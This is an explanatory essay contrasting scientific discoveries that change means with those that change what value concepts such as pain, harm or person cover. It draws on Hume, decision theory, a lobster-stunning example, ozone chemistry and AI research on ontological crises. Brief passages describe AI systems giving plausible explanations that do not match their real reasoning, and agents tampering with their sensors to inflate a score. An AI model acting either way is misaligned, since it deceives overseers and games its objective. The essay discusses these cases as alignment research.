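# Scientific discoveries that change means and discoveries that change what value concepts apply to

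## What separates a discovery about means from a discovery about what a value concept covers?

Scientific findings can affect what people have reason to do by giving them better means or by changing what a value concept covers. If chemists develop a painkiller that lasts longer than existing ones and has milder side effects, doctors will prescribe it and some older treatments will fall out of use, but nobody has to rethink what pain is or who can suffer it. If physiologists find good evidence that crabs feel pain, people do have to rethink which creatures can suffer it, even though the evidence offers no new way to relieve pain. Cooks, who drop live crabs into boiling water every day, then have reason to reconsider the practice.

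The painkiller is a means-changing discovery because it changes which actions bring about an outcome, or what people must give up to get it, while people value the outcome as before. The evidence about crabs is an application-changing discovery. It changes whether a value concept applies to a case that people already knew and could already describe. A value concept is one whose application gives someone a reason to act or to hold back, such as "person", "pain", "harm" or "death". "Igneous" is not a value concept, since learning that a rock is igneous gives nobody a reason to do anything with it unless they wanted igneous rock. The names used here are descriptive labels, not established terms. Moral philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have each described parts of the contrast between the two kinds of discovery, mostly under other names.

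A concept's application conditions are whatever must be true of a case for the concept to apply to it. For pain, they might include an unpleasant feeling, a certain kind of nerve activity, or both, and a person can use the word competently for a lifetime without deciding which. A finding can therefore change the application of "pain" in two situations. In the first, everyone already accepts the conditions and lacks only a fact. If people agree that a creature with an unpleasant feeling is in pain, and the evidence convinces them that crabs have such feelings, they can conclude that crabs feel pain without debating what the word means. In the second, researchers find a case in which features that used to occur together no longer do, such as nerve activity without any sign of feeling. People may then have to work out which feature they had meant by the word before they can say whether it applies.

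### Hume's two ways in which reason influences conduct

David Hume drew an early version of this contrast in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The motive has to come from a passion, his word for desires, aversions and emotions generally. In the section's twelfth paragraph, he allowed that reason can still influence conduct in exactly two ways. It can arouse a passion by revealing "the existence of something which is a proper object" for it, or it can discover connections of cause and effect and so supply the means of acting on a passion.

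Hume's example is a man who sees a piece of fruit from a distance and takes it to be delicious when it is disagreeable. The man also chooses a way of reaching it that will not work. Hume denied that any other kind of error could enter into our reasoning about actions. He wanted to show that neither error is a moral fault, because we pity the man rather than blame him, and that morality therefore cannot consist in getting such judgments right. His classification of errors is useful whether or not that argument succeeds.

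In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume describes what happens when someone corrects such mistakes. If the man learns that the fruit tastes bad, he stops longing for it. If he learns that a certain action will not get him the fruit, he becomes indifferent to the action, which he cared about only as a means, but he still wants the fruit and looks for another way to get it. The crab and the painkiller differ in very nearly the same way, since facts about the object can start or end a concern, while facts about means redirect one that already exists.

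Hume's example fits the modern distinction better than his wording does. He described one kind of unreasonable passion as a hope or fear that rests on belief in objects which do not exist. Somebody who is afraid of a ghost has made that mistake. Nobody ever doubted that crabs exist, but nobody in Hume's story doubts that the fruit exists either; the man sees a real fruit and is wrong about what it is like. "Existence" must therefore also cover misjudging a known object, so that what fails to exist is a *delicious* fruit on that branch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* suggests the same reading, as it paraphrases the mistaken judgment as one about whether a source of pleasure or uneasiness exists.

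In Hume's fruit example, the man knows what it would be for a fruit to be pleasant and lacks only a fact about this one, which he could learn by taking a bite. The example offers no model for cases in which people have the facts but are still unsure whether a word covers what they see. Hume came closest to such a case with an oak sapling that grows up beneath its parent tree, overtops it and kills it. He observed that the same relations hold between the two trees as between a murdered parent and the child who committed the murder, yet no one finds the sapling guilty. He concluded that people cannot discover guilt by comparing relations, and he attributed the judgment to sentiment. On his view, a dispute that remains once the facts are known would probably not be a matter for discovery at all, though many later philosophers would disagree.

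Hume's text also contains an objection to drawing this distinction at all. He described the error about the fruit in causal terms, as supposing that pleasure or pain lies in an object that has no tendency to produce it. If whether a thing is worth wanting depends only on what it would cause in the person who gets it, both of the man's errors are about cause and effect. Likewise, a cook who wants to cause no pain and learns that boiling crabs causes it seems to have learned an ordinary fact about the results of his actions.

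The crab finding does change which of the cook's actions cause pain, but only because it changes which creatures the word "pain" covers. The painkiller changes what relieves pain without changing what the word covers. An example from the economist Ekkehart Schlicht's *Gestalt Justice* (2001) makes the difference easier to see. Schlicht combined a basic value judgment, that it is good to be healthy, with a factual judgment, that staying in bed will restore one's health, and derived a further value judgment, that it is good to stay in bed. If bed rest turns out to slow recovery, the derived judgment falls and the basic one stands. The reasoning about crabs has the same form: it is bad to cause needless pain, a crab in boiling water is in pain, so it is bad to boil live crabs needlessly. Here too, the basic judgment stands if the factual premise turns out to be false. But Schlicht's factual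 premise connects an action with its result, while the premise about crabs places a case under a concept.

### A change in how much something matters

People who agree completely on what a thing is can still come to care about it to different degrees. Two cooks might both accept that crabs feel pain, but one stops boiling them alive and the other doesn't care. They don't disagree about any fact about crabs. This difference in valuation is neither a discovery about means nor a discovery about what a concept covers.

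Hume thought reason had nothing more to contribute at this point. He held that when a passion rests on no false belief and picks no inadequate means, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. His notorious example was that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters disagree about whether this makes him an instrumentalist, for whom practical reason consists in finding means, or a sceptic who denied that practical reason exists. On both readings he denied that reason can evaluate ends. Moral rationalists of the period, such as Samuel Clarke, held that moral standards are themselves requirements of reason, and a rationalist will think that the cook who shrugs has made a mistake that argument could correct. The distinction between application and valuation does not depend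 on who is right. Whether a crab is in pain is a different question from how much its pain should weigh with a cook, even if both have correct answers.

Observers often mistake a disagreement about what a value applies to for a disagreement about the value itself. Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagine a poor society whose members go hungry but refuse to eat cows. Its values look alien until one learns that its members believe human souls pass into animals after death, especially into cows. Visitors and locals agree that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, but disagree about whether a cow could be her. If one side persuaded the other about what happens to souls, the persuaded side would change its view of whether the prohibition covers cows while still accepting the prohibition.

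The same chapter contains a case about means, although Rachels and Rachels do not separate the two kinds of discovery. Explorers reported that parents among the Arctic peoples they called Eskimos sometimes killed healthy infants, and readers took this for indifference to children. Rachels and Rachels attribute the practice to scarce food, the lack of birth control, nursing that lasted four years or longer, and a nomadic life in which a mother could carry only one baby. These parents did not doubt that a newborn was a child, and they protected their babies when conditions allowed. They differed from the readers in how hard it was to keep every child alive. Reliable contraception would have changed the practice without changing what anybody thought about infants. The cow example is invented and the account of the Arctic is a brief reconstruction, so neither proves much about how often apparent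 conflicts of value can be explained this way. Rachels and Rachels claim only that cultures disagree about morality less than they seem to.

In a 1939 paper on ethical relativism, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker asked whether groups that judge a practice differently have the same practice in mind (Edward Ragsdale discusses the paper in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, 2003). His main example was interest on loans. In biblical times people generally borrowed out of vital need, and a lender who charged interest was exploiting that need. Under capitalism borrowers put the money to productive use, and interest gives the lender a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that money-lending had two different meanings, each with its own fitting valuation, and that the valuation of usury had not changed. Solomon Asch later wrote that to refute Duncker, a relativist would have to show that people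 can attach opposed evaluations to the identical situation, which is also a good definition of a pure difference in valuation.

In the lending example, lending itself came to play a different part in economic life, and "exploitation" no longer described the typical case. This was not a discovery, because nobody learned anything new about ancient loans. In an application-changing discovery, people learn something new about a case that has itself stayed the same.

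Duncker's general thesis is that meaning and value always vary together. A more serious worry is that this thesis becomes true by definition if every difference in valuation counts as a sign that the parties must understand the situation differently, because then no observation could reveal a difference in valuation alone. Ragsdale insists that the question is empirical. His evidence comes from a 1985 study with the Rokeach Value Survey, a questionnaire on which people rank value words by personal importance. He asked his subjects to interpret the words they had ranked, and found that interpretation tended to shift with rank. What one person meant by "equality" when ranking it first was far from what another meant when ranking it last. This is a good reason to distrust value words as evidence of shared meaning, but the study does not show whether people who had first agreed on a meaning would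 then have ranked it alike.

One would have to get both parties to agree on a description of the case that covers everything either thinks relevant, and then see whether they still judge it differently. This is easy enough with the cow but much harder with abortion, which Ragsdale uses as a modern example. He notes that opponents generally regard the fetus as fully human and that supporters generally deny this, and he treats the dispute as one about beliefs. Yet two people may accept every fact of embryology and still disagree about whether the fetus is "fully human". Because that phrase may already include a value judgment, it is unclear whether they differ over how a concept applies or over the value of something whose nature they agree on.

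### Replanning, and asking what a goal was about

A discovery about means changes an agent's expectations about what leads to good outcomes, but not its view of which outcomes are good. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed takes another road to the same destination. Even a large discovery of this kind only requires the agent to plan again, so an agent whose goals never change can accommodate any number of them.

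A discovery that changes what a value concept applies to can leave an agent unsure what to plan for. Suppose a charity's founders pledged it to reducing animal suffering and had dogs and horses in mind. If its trustees then read evidence that crabs may be able to suffer, they can look up what crabs need, but that will not tell them whether the pledge covers crabs. They have to ask whether the founders meant the animals they were thinking of or any animal that turns out to be capable of suffering. Nobody had to answer that question while both readings seemed to cover the same animals.

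The problem appears in a more radical form in research on artificial agents. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goals refer to things in its ontology, the kinds of things and states it uses to model the world. In one of his examples, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all, so its goal may refer to something its model no longer contains. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals are stated in an ontology it has replaced, and pointed out that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards those goals. He also proposed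 a mathematical procedure for translating old goals into new models, but called it ad hoc. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such crises as cases in which objects we value turn out to be missing from "better" models of the world.

De Blanc remarked that humans have ontological crises too. The reference entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that earlier aims have become obsolete or even meaningless. This is the one case that matches Hume's wording exactly, because the believer concludes that the object of the passion does not exist.

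Ontological crises and application-changing discoveries overlap but are not the same. "Crab" and "pain" both remain in use after the evidence about crabs comes in, and only the connection between them is new, whereas in the temperature example the terms of the goal are themselves no longer in use. Not every ontological crisis calls for much reflection. De Blanc also imagined an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions, and then learns that there are five. Almost anyone would say that it should still go to the right-hand end, although de Blanc allowed that one might, at a stretch, send it to the fourth position. Even here, somebody has to choose between the end and the fourth position, which were the same place in the agent's old model.

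An agent can avoid the difficulty if its goals refer only to its own sensory input, because a new theory of the world does not change the set of possible inputs. De Blanc considered this solution and found it unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and its sensory input is only a proxy for that. The difficulty therefore arises only for agents whose goals concern something beyond their own experience, as most human goals do.

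*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives a thought experiment in which it becomes unclear what a value concept covers. Developers train an AI system to value transparency, by which they mean that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later systems can produce clear, plausible explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. The original training cannot favour either clarity or faithfulness, because nobody had distinguished them when the developers specified the value. This problem differs from distributional shift, a statistical mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives. Developers can in principle detect distributional shift and correct it by retraining on new data. To retrain a system for transparency here, they would first have to decide whether a clear but invented explanation counts as transparent.

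## How can the distinction be stated exactly?

Decision theorists usually evaluate an action by its expected value. They list the states the action might lead to, multiply the value of each state by its probability, and add the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show how values can be given numbers. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale of value from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

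This calculation goes straight from a state to its value. To tell a discovery about means from a discovery about what a value concept covers, one has to add a step in which the agent applies its value concepts to the state:

Expected value of action a = the sum, over all states s, of P(s | a) × V(c(s))

P(s | a) is the probability that state s results if the agent takes action a. The function c lists the value concepts that apply to s, such as "pain" or "death", together with anything else the agent cares about, such as money spent. V is the value the agent gives to a state with those features.

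A means-changing discovery changes P, and an application-changing discovery changes c. If the agent comes to care more or less about pain, V changes. If the agent replaces its ontology, the states change, and c may be undefined on the new states because it assigned concepts only to the old ones.

Other models of choice separate c from V under different names. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on teaching human values to AI systems, uses a "grounding function" to score each option against each value. If the options are trips and the value is efficiency, the score might be the negative of the travel time. A separate function, which can differ between agents, combines the scores into an overall ranking. Two travellers can therefore agree that the train is slower than the plane but disagree about how much speed matters.

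*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes a model in which a "perception function" assigns a set of properties to each option, and the agent's basic preferences rank these sets. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. If he comes to perceive them as different, he may prefer one, although his ranking of sets of properties has not changed. But the perception function is broader than c, because it changes whenever the agent attends to different properties. In one example, a person who used to choose rich food suffers from gallstones and then cares only whether food is healthy. His perception function has changed, although he hasn't discovered that the food he used to choose wasn't rich.

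### A lobster and two findings

Suppose a cook counts the pain of a lobster boiled alive as a harm of 100, but thinks the probability that lobsters feel pain at all is 0.04. He can stun the lobster first, which prevents the pain with probability 0.8 but takes time and equipment that he values at 5 on the same scale. (All the numbers are invented.) Boiling a lobster alive then has an expected harm of 0.04 × 100, or 4. Stunning would remove 80% of that, or 3.2, which is less than 5, so it is not worthwhile.

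In one case, a manufacturer brings out an equally reliable stunner that costs 2. Stunning a lobster still prevents an expected harm of 3.2, which is more than 2, so the cook should start stunning his lobsters. In the other case, the old stunner is still the only one for sale, but new evidence raises the probability that lobsters feel pain to 0.5. The expected harm of boiling one alive rises to 50, and stunning prevents 40 of that at a cost of 5, so the cook should again start stunning. Someone watching him cook could not tell which of the two findings he had learned about.

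The difference appears in the value of outcomes described in terms the cook could have used before either finding, such as "boiled alive". The cook is unsure whether "pain" applies to this outcome, so c has to return a probability rather than a yes or no, and V multiplies the negative value of pain by that probability.

| | At the start | Stunner costs 2 | Probability of pain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
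| Value of the outcome "boiled alive" | −4 | −4 | −50 |
| Expected value of stunning first | −5.8 | −2.8 | −15 |
| Better choice | Boil alive | Stun first | Stun first |

The figure of −5.8 combines the stunner's price of 5 with a 0.2 chance that it fails and the lobster is boiled alive. The cheaper stunner changes P, because stunning now leads to states in which the cook has spent 2 instead of 5, but the value of each state stays the same. The evidence about pain does not change P, because it does not make any action more or less likely to end with a lobster boiled alive. It changes the value of that outcome from −4 to −50.

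Research on better equipment could not have done the same. While the probability of pain is 0.04, even a stunner that never failed would prevent an expected harm of only 4, less than the 5 it costs. With the original stunner, the cook should change his mind only if the probability of pain rises above 0.0625.

A change in V could produce the same numbers as the evidence. If the cook still gave lobster pain a probability of 0.04 but came to value it at −1,250, the value of "boiled alive" would again be −50, and the rest of the last column would also match. His choices about lobsters depend only on the probability multiplied by the value, so they cannot show which of the two has changed, but his choices about other animals might. If he counts pain alike in every species and has come to care more about it, he will also give up more to spare a pig pain, since he never doubted that pigs can feel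 it, whereas if he has only learned something about lobsters, he will treat pigs as before.

### The line moves with the description of the states

This definition has a weakness, which is that it depends on which states one lists. One could replace "boiled alive" with two states, "boiled alive and in pain" and "boiled alive and not in pain", worth −100 and 0. Whatever the evidence, the word "pain" certainly applies to the first and certainly does not apply to the second. The evidence then raises the probability of the painful state from 0.04 to 0.5 but changes neither c nor V. Under the formula, the evidence now counts as a means-changing discovery, an ordinary update about a hidden fact, even though the lobster, the evidence and the cook's decision are the same as before.

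Decision theorists have good reasons to prefer the longer list. Johanna Thoma describes the table that has been standard since Leonard Savage's 1954 work, in which the rows are actions and the columns are conditions outside the agent's control that matter to the choice. In her example, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. "Lobsters feel pain" would work as well as "the boat is seaworthy" as a column heading. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, likewise assumes that a proper description of an alternative covers at least everything that matters to the agent. A cook who cares about pain and follows this rule will include pain in his states from the start, which makes c redundant.

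A change in means can also count as a change in value if outcomes are described less finely. Suppose the cook lists "stunned first" as a single outcome, without saying whether the stunner worked. Engineers then raise the stunner's reliability from 0.8 to 0.95 at the same price. The value of "stunned first" rises from −5.8 to −5.2, while the probability that he reaches this outcome by using the stunner stays at 1. The better equipment has changed the value of a described outcome, as the evidence about pain did in the table.

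Schwarz gives a similar example. If an option is described only as "carrying an umbrella", rain is a good reason to prefer it. Once the description includes whether the person stays warm and dry, rain stops being a reason to prefer one outcome to another, because hardly anyone cares about rain for its own sake. He concludes that people use the word "reason" both for what ultimately matters to them and for facts that suggest an option will promote it.

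The distinction therefore needs a fixed description, and the natural choice is the one people had before the discovery, since an application-changing discovery concerns a case they already knew and could already describe. One can then write felt pain into the model and still keep the two findings apart, by splitting the probability of a state into two factors:

P(s | a) = P(description | a) × P(hidden fact | description)

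The stunner changes the probability that an action leads to an outcome fitting a given description, while the evidence about lobsters changes the probability that a lobster feels pain, given that it is "boiled alive". This distinction works only if the action affects pain solely through what the description mentions. If lobsters suffered more in water that heats slowly than in water that is already boiling, "boiled alive" would be too coarse and would have to be split into two descriptions.

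Both factors are ordinary probabilities, so a cook who only wants to make the right choice tonight can multiply them without tracking which one changed. The difference matters for other choices, his or anyone else's. The probability of pain given "boiled alive" affects the evaluation of every action that can end that way, even in kitchens with no stunner, while a cheaper stunner matters only to people who could use one.

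Dietrich and List argue that listing finer outcomes does not always allow an apparent change of preference to be treated as an update on new information. They object first that the agent must already have given every relevant outcome a probability above zero. The cook who started at 0.04 meets this condition. A cook who was certain that lobsters feel nothing does not, since Bayes's rule can never raise a probability of zero, and a cook who had never thought about the question had no probability to update. Their second objection is that the agent would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, which is psychologically implausible. The third is that people sometimes switch back and forth between preferences, while information can only rule possibilities out. This objection has less force here because it applies mainly to shifts of attention, and few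 discoveries come and go with the context.

Adding detail to the states also requires a fact to add. The description of a lobster can include "in pain" only if there is a fact about whether the lobster is in pain. It is disputed whether every question about applying a value concept has a factual answer, or whether people must sometimes decide.

### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

An agent in an ontological crisis no longer believes in its old states, so it cannot solve its problem by adding detail to them. The method de Blanc proposed in 2011 translates the value of the old states to the new ones. It applies only to models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and its action and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. The next state then determines the probability of each possible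 sensor reading. The old and new models can have different numbers of states, but they must have the same possible actions and readings.

The method centers on a map from the new model to the old one. For each new state, the map gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a new state has a 0.5 probability of corresponding to an old state worth 1 and a 0.5 probability of corresponding to an old state worth 0, its utility is 0.5.

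To choose the map, de Blanc added a second one from the old model to the new, and required that the pair let each model simulate the other. If one translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The old model's predicted sensor readings for the translated state should also be close to the new model's predictions for the original state. Both requirements apply in the opposite direction as well. De Blanc measured each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and added up the results. A program then adjusted the two maps little by little to make the total as small as it could.

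De Blanc tested the method on the corridor that turns out to have five places instead of four. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the old corridor, its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points and got several different solutions. In the best one, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one. The second place corresponds to the old second place and the fourth to the old third, while the middle place is split almost evenly between the old second and third (0.503 and 0.496). The right end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1, and every other place has 0.

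This method sends the agent to the right end rather than to the fourth place from the left, because at the right end the agent sees what it used to see at its goal, and trying to step right still leaves it where it is. Neither is true of the fourth place in the longer corridor. More generally, the method gives every new state a utility without anyone having to reinterpret the goal.

But the method cannot take account of why anyone chose the goal. Suppose the designers wanted the agent at the right end because it could recharge from a socket there, three steps from the left-hand wall. In the longer corridor, the socket is in the fourth place, but the method still sends the agent to the fifth. De Blanc stipulated that the map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. Utilities are used only after the map is complete, so two agents with opposite goals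 would get the same map.

De Blanc's map translates some goals incorrectly even when they have no hidden purpose. If the agent's goal had been to stand next to the right end, its utility would have been 1 at the third place of the old corridor. The map then correctly gives 1 to the fourth place of the new corridor, but it also gives about 0.5 to the middle place, which is not next to either end. The utility of a new state is also always an average of old utilities, so no new state can be better than the best old one or worse than the worst. An agent that discovered a form of suffering worse than any in its old model could therefore not represent it as worse.

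### Why matching predictions is not enough

An old model of lobsters might contain the state "in pain", with a utility of −100, where a new model contains the state "withdrawal reflex active". Both models predict the same thrashing, response to heat and effect of an anaesthetic, so de Blanc's method can match the two states perfectly and give the reflex a utility of −100. Yet a biologist might have adopted the new model because she thinks that the reflex involves no feeling. Since the models make the same predictions about every observation, those predictions cannot show whether she is right. A method that ignores labels treats the two states as the same, but the biologist and her opponents disagree about whether they are.

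Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked a more general question about two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They proved that one agent can be sure its own variable is computable from whatever variable the other uses only if its variable satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once the variable is known, one set of observations carries no further information about another. For example, someone who knows a die's bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones. The second, redundancy, is that each set of observations is enough on its own to determine the variable, as any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to reveal the bicycle's colour. Redundancy is necessary because the other agent might use one of the sets of observations as its hidden variable, and the first agent could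 then compute its own variable only if that set alone determined it.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent, and their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated chunks of the gas all have the same temperature, and their details are independent of one another once the temperature is fixed. Any new model that makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains how they are related will therefore contain enough information to recover the temperature. This guarantee helps an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, but it doesn't cover a goal stated in terms of the path of a single atom.

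Pain in lobsters looks more like the atom than the temperature. To satisfy redundancy, it would have to be possible to tell whether an animal was in pain from its behaviour alone, and also from recordings of its nerves alone. People who disagree about lobsters disagree about whether either would be enough. A variable may still be translatable without a guarantee. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, babies learn words from a handful of examples and neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts, so different minds often arrive at the same concepts in practice. But even a guaranteed translation only lets the agent compute its old variable. If that variable was "withdraws from heat", the agent can translate it perfectly and still not know whether a lobster that withdraws from heat is in pain.

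### Goals that match nothing in the new model

De Blanc's map has to assign every new state to some old state or mixture of old states, so it cannot show that a new state resembles nothing in the old model. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, described a scheme in which the search for a match can fail, though he was mainly addressing a different problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that an agent whose utility depends on its observations will tamper with them, if it can, to maximize its score. Hibbard proposed that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the model. In one of his examples, the agent scores points by predicting the next value of a variable that its sensor reports. It can expect an average of 0.875 points per step if it leaves the sensor alone and 0.5 if it overrides it, so it has no reason to tamper.

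The designers of such an agent do not know in advance what model it will learn, so they cannot define its goal by pointing to part of the model. They have to write a specification, which might include names, descriptions and pictures, and rely on the agent to find something that fits. In Hibbard's example, a utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and some property of it that matches "healthy". In a simpler example, the goal refers to the one environmental variable that the agent does not observe. The agent learns a model with three variables and observes two of them, so only one can match. But Hibbard noted that the model might have contained no unobserved variable, or several. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. A match may also change later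 if the agent keeps learning.

In the formula, c is undefined if the specification matches nothing. If it matches several things, the agent has no instruction about which to use as c. If it matches exactly one thing, but not the one the designers meant, the agent gets no warning. Hibbard expected his approach to work for agents in the physical world because people know enough about that world to write specifications that will fit. That is plausible for John Smith, whom a photograph and an address might identify. It is less plausible for pain, because designers who cannot say what would count as pain in a lobster cannot specify what the agent should look for.

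Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the concept "human", whose coverage he expected to change. He wanted a powerful AI system to serve human values, and he thought that technology might produce new kinds of beings whose values should also count. One approach he suggested was to redefine the set of humans at regular intervals, with the current members deciding by consensus who is human. The system would adopt each new definition whether or not its existing utility function favoured the change. Under this rule, "human" could come to cover beings that nobody had imagined when the system was built, but which beings it covered would depend on who belonged to the first set.

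## Can a discovery about means also change what is valued?

The science a discovery belongs to does not settle whether it changes only means or also what value concepts apply to. Biologists who study crabs or embryos might find something that changes what "pain" or "person" covers. Chemists find out how to make substances and what those substances do, and this can change which acts count as "harmful", "dangerous" or "reckless", because these words, like many others used to judge acts, refer to what an act causes or might cause. Chemistry has less effect on how people judge outcomes. It rarely gives anyone a reason to think better or worse of cancer, for example.

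### How using a spray can became harmful

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could burn, corrode metal or poison people. The gases were also ideal for pushing the contents out of spray cans. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, an educational text, sales of spray cans that used CFCs had reached 2.3 billion a year by 1968.

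In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gas went. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they survive in the lower atmosphere and slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged, so it can repeat both steps many times. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise harm living things on the ground. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a short note on the two chemists' work, reports that countries agreed on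 a protocol to control emissions in September 1987.

People learned of another way to cause skin cancer from this finding, but they didn't have to think differently about the disease itself, which was as bad in 1975 as in 1973. In the formula for expected value, the finding changed the probabilities P, but not the concepts c or the values V. It was a means-changing discovery, although it revealed a harm instead of a new method.

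But the finding also made "harmful" apply to using a spray can, an act people already knew and could describe. "Harmful" is a value concept, since learning that an act is harmful gives one a reason not to do it. So the finding was also an application-changing discovery for this concept.

The two descriptions are compatible because harm is a causal concept. To call an act harmful is to say that it brings about something bad. One can write the expected harm of an act a, compared with an alternative b, as:

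Harm(a) = the sum, over all states s, of [P(s | a) − P(s | b)] × B(s)

B(s) measures how much damage state s contains, such as cases of skin cancer. If a is spraying and b is using a pump bottle, people before 1974 would have thought that P(s | a) and P(s | b) were the same for every state with skin cancer in it, so the harm of spraying was zero. Molina and Rowland's result made the two probabilities differ, which raised the harm above zero without changing B. Because P is part of the definition of harm, any finding about what an act causes can change whether the act is harmful.

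A finding can also make an act count as harmful by changing B. Evidence that lobsters feel pain makes boiling them alive count as harming them, even if nobody learns anything new about what hot water does to a lobster's body. So when scientists show that an act is harmful, one still has to ask whether they found a new effect of the act or learned that a familiar effect was bad.

Pain is different because the word names a state that a creature is in, not what an act leads to. If engineers found a way to remove chlorine from the stratosphere, spraying deodorant would stop being harmful, even though the gas and the act would be the same. But if a lobster felt pain when it was boiled last week, no later invention could change that. Some philosophers define pain partly by its causes and effects, as the state that injury typically produces and that typically makes an animal pull away. Even on their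 definition, a paralysed animal can be in pain, because the definition requires only that such states usually have this effect.

The formula hides this difference if the states are too coarse. Someone who lists "deodorant sprayed" as a single outcome will find that its value dropped in 1974, just as the value of "boiled alive" dropped for the cook who read new evidence about lobsters. But the ozone loss and the skin cancer are separate, later events, and people could observe them and agree that they were bad without having heard of spray cans. A model with a long enough time span will include them as further states, and the value of each will stay the same. Adding later states doesn't help with the lobster, because its pain is not a later event that the cook could wait for and inspect.

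Whether the ozone finding calls for more than replanning depends on how people have stated their goals. A government that wanted to limit skin cancer could keep that goal and add CFCs to its list of causes. If a deodorant company had promised never to sell a harmful product, the same finding would have brought its main product under the promise. But the company would not have had to ask what it had meant by "harmful", because the conditions for applying the word had not changed.

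If someone had pointed out that one spray can among 2.3 billion makes no measurable difference, people would have had to ask whether using it was harmful. Using the can is harmful if an act counts as harmful whenever many acts like it do damage together, but perhaps not if each act has to make a noticeable difference by itself. Before 1974, few people who used spray cans had needed to choose between these definitions of harm, and the chemistry does not show which is correct.

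Burning carbon for transport is a similar case to CFCs. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) point out that its benefits were obvious at once, while the harm to air quality and climate took much longer to see. People who once thought several long-haul holidays a year permissible may stop thinking so when they learn how much harm the flights do. Opinion on nuclear power may be moving in the other direction, as people who worry about climate change come to see it as more viable despite its risks. In both examples, people change their judgment of an act after learning about its effects.

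### Six ways in which technology can change moral views

A new technology can also affect moral views without anyone learning about hidden harms, by changing what people can do and what they must give up to do it. Danaher and Sætra list six mechanisms of what they and others call technomoral change. They focus on changes in what people believe to be good or right and in how people act on those beliefs, and leave open whether the moral truth ever changes.

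Two of the mechanisms concern decisions. Technology can add options, which may create new obligations or take away old excuses. Danaher and Sætra's main example of an added option is the mechanical ventilator, which led doctors to reconsider what counts as death. Similarly, someone with a car can promise to attend two parties on the same evening, and someone with a mobile phone can no longer say they were unreachable because they were out. Technology can also make an existing option easier or harder to choose. Social media made it less risky to insult strangers, who can no longer retaliate in person. Camera phones made it more dangerous for a girl in a conservative religious community to break its rules, even among friends.

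Three more concern relationships. Technology can enable new ones, with people far away or perhaps with robots. It can change what people in a relationship expect of each other. According to one account, washing machines and ready meals gave women time for careers and led others to expect them to have one. According to another, people began to expect cleaner clothes, and so expected women to do more housework overall. Danaher and Sætra don't choose between these accounts. Technology can also change who has power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers and found that salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone.

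The sixth mechanism is a change in moral perception through new information, mental models or metaphors. Danaher and Sætra's best-known example comes from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argued that ultrasound images present the fetus as an independent being and a possible patient. The images probably strengthen the conviction of someone who already thinks of the fetus as a child, but someone else may come to see a patient whose suffering doctors could prevent, in some cases by abortion.

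Options and costs belong with discoveries about means. Perception looks closer to discoveries about application, but some changes in perception are not discoveries. An ultrasound picture may make a fetus look more like a baby to people who already knew its shape. If they then call it a person, their view of what "person" covers has changed without any new fact to justify the change. Danaher and Sætra also observe that the other five mechanisms depend partly on perception, because a new option or a lower cost cannot affect anyone's moral views until people notice it.

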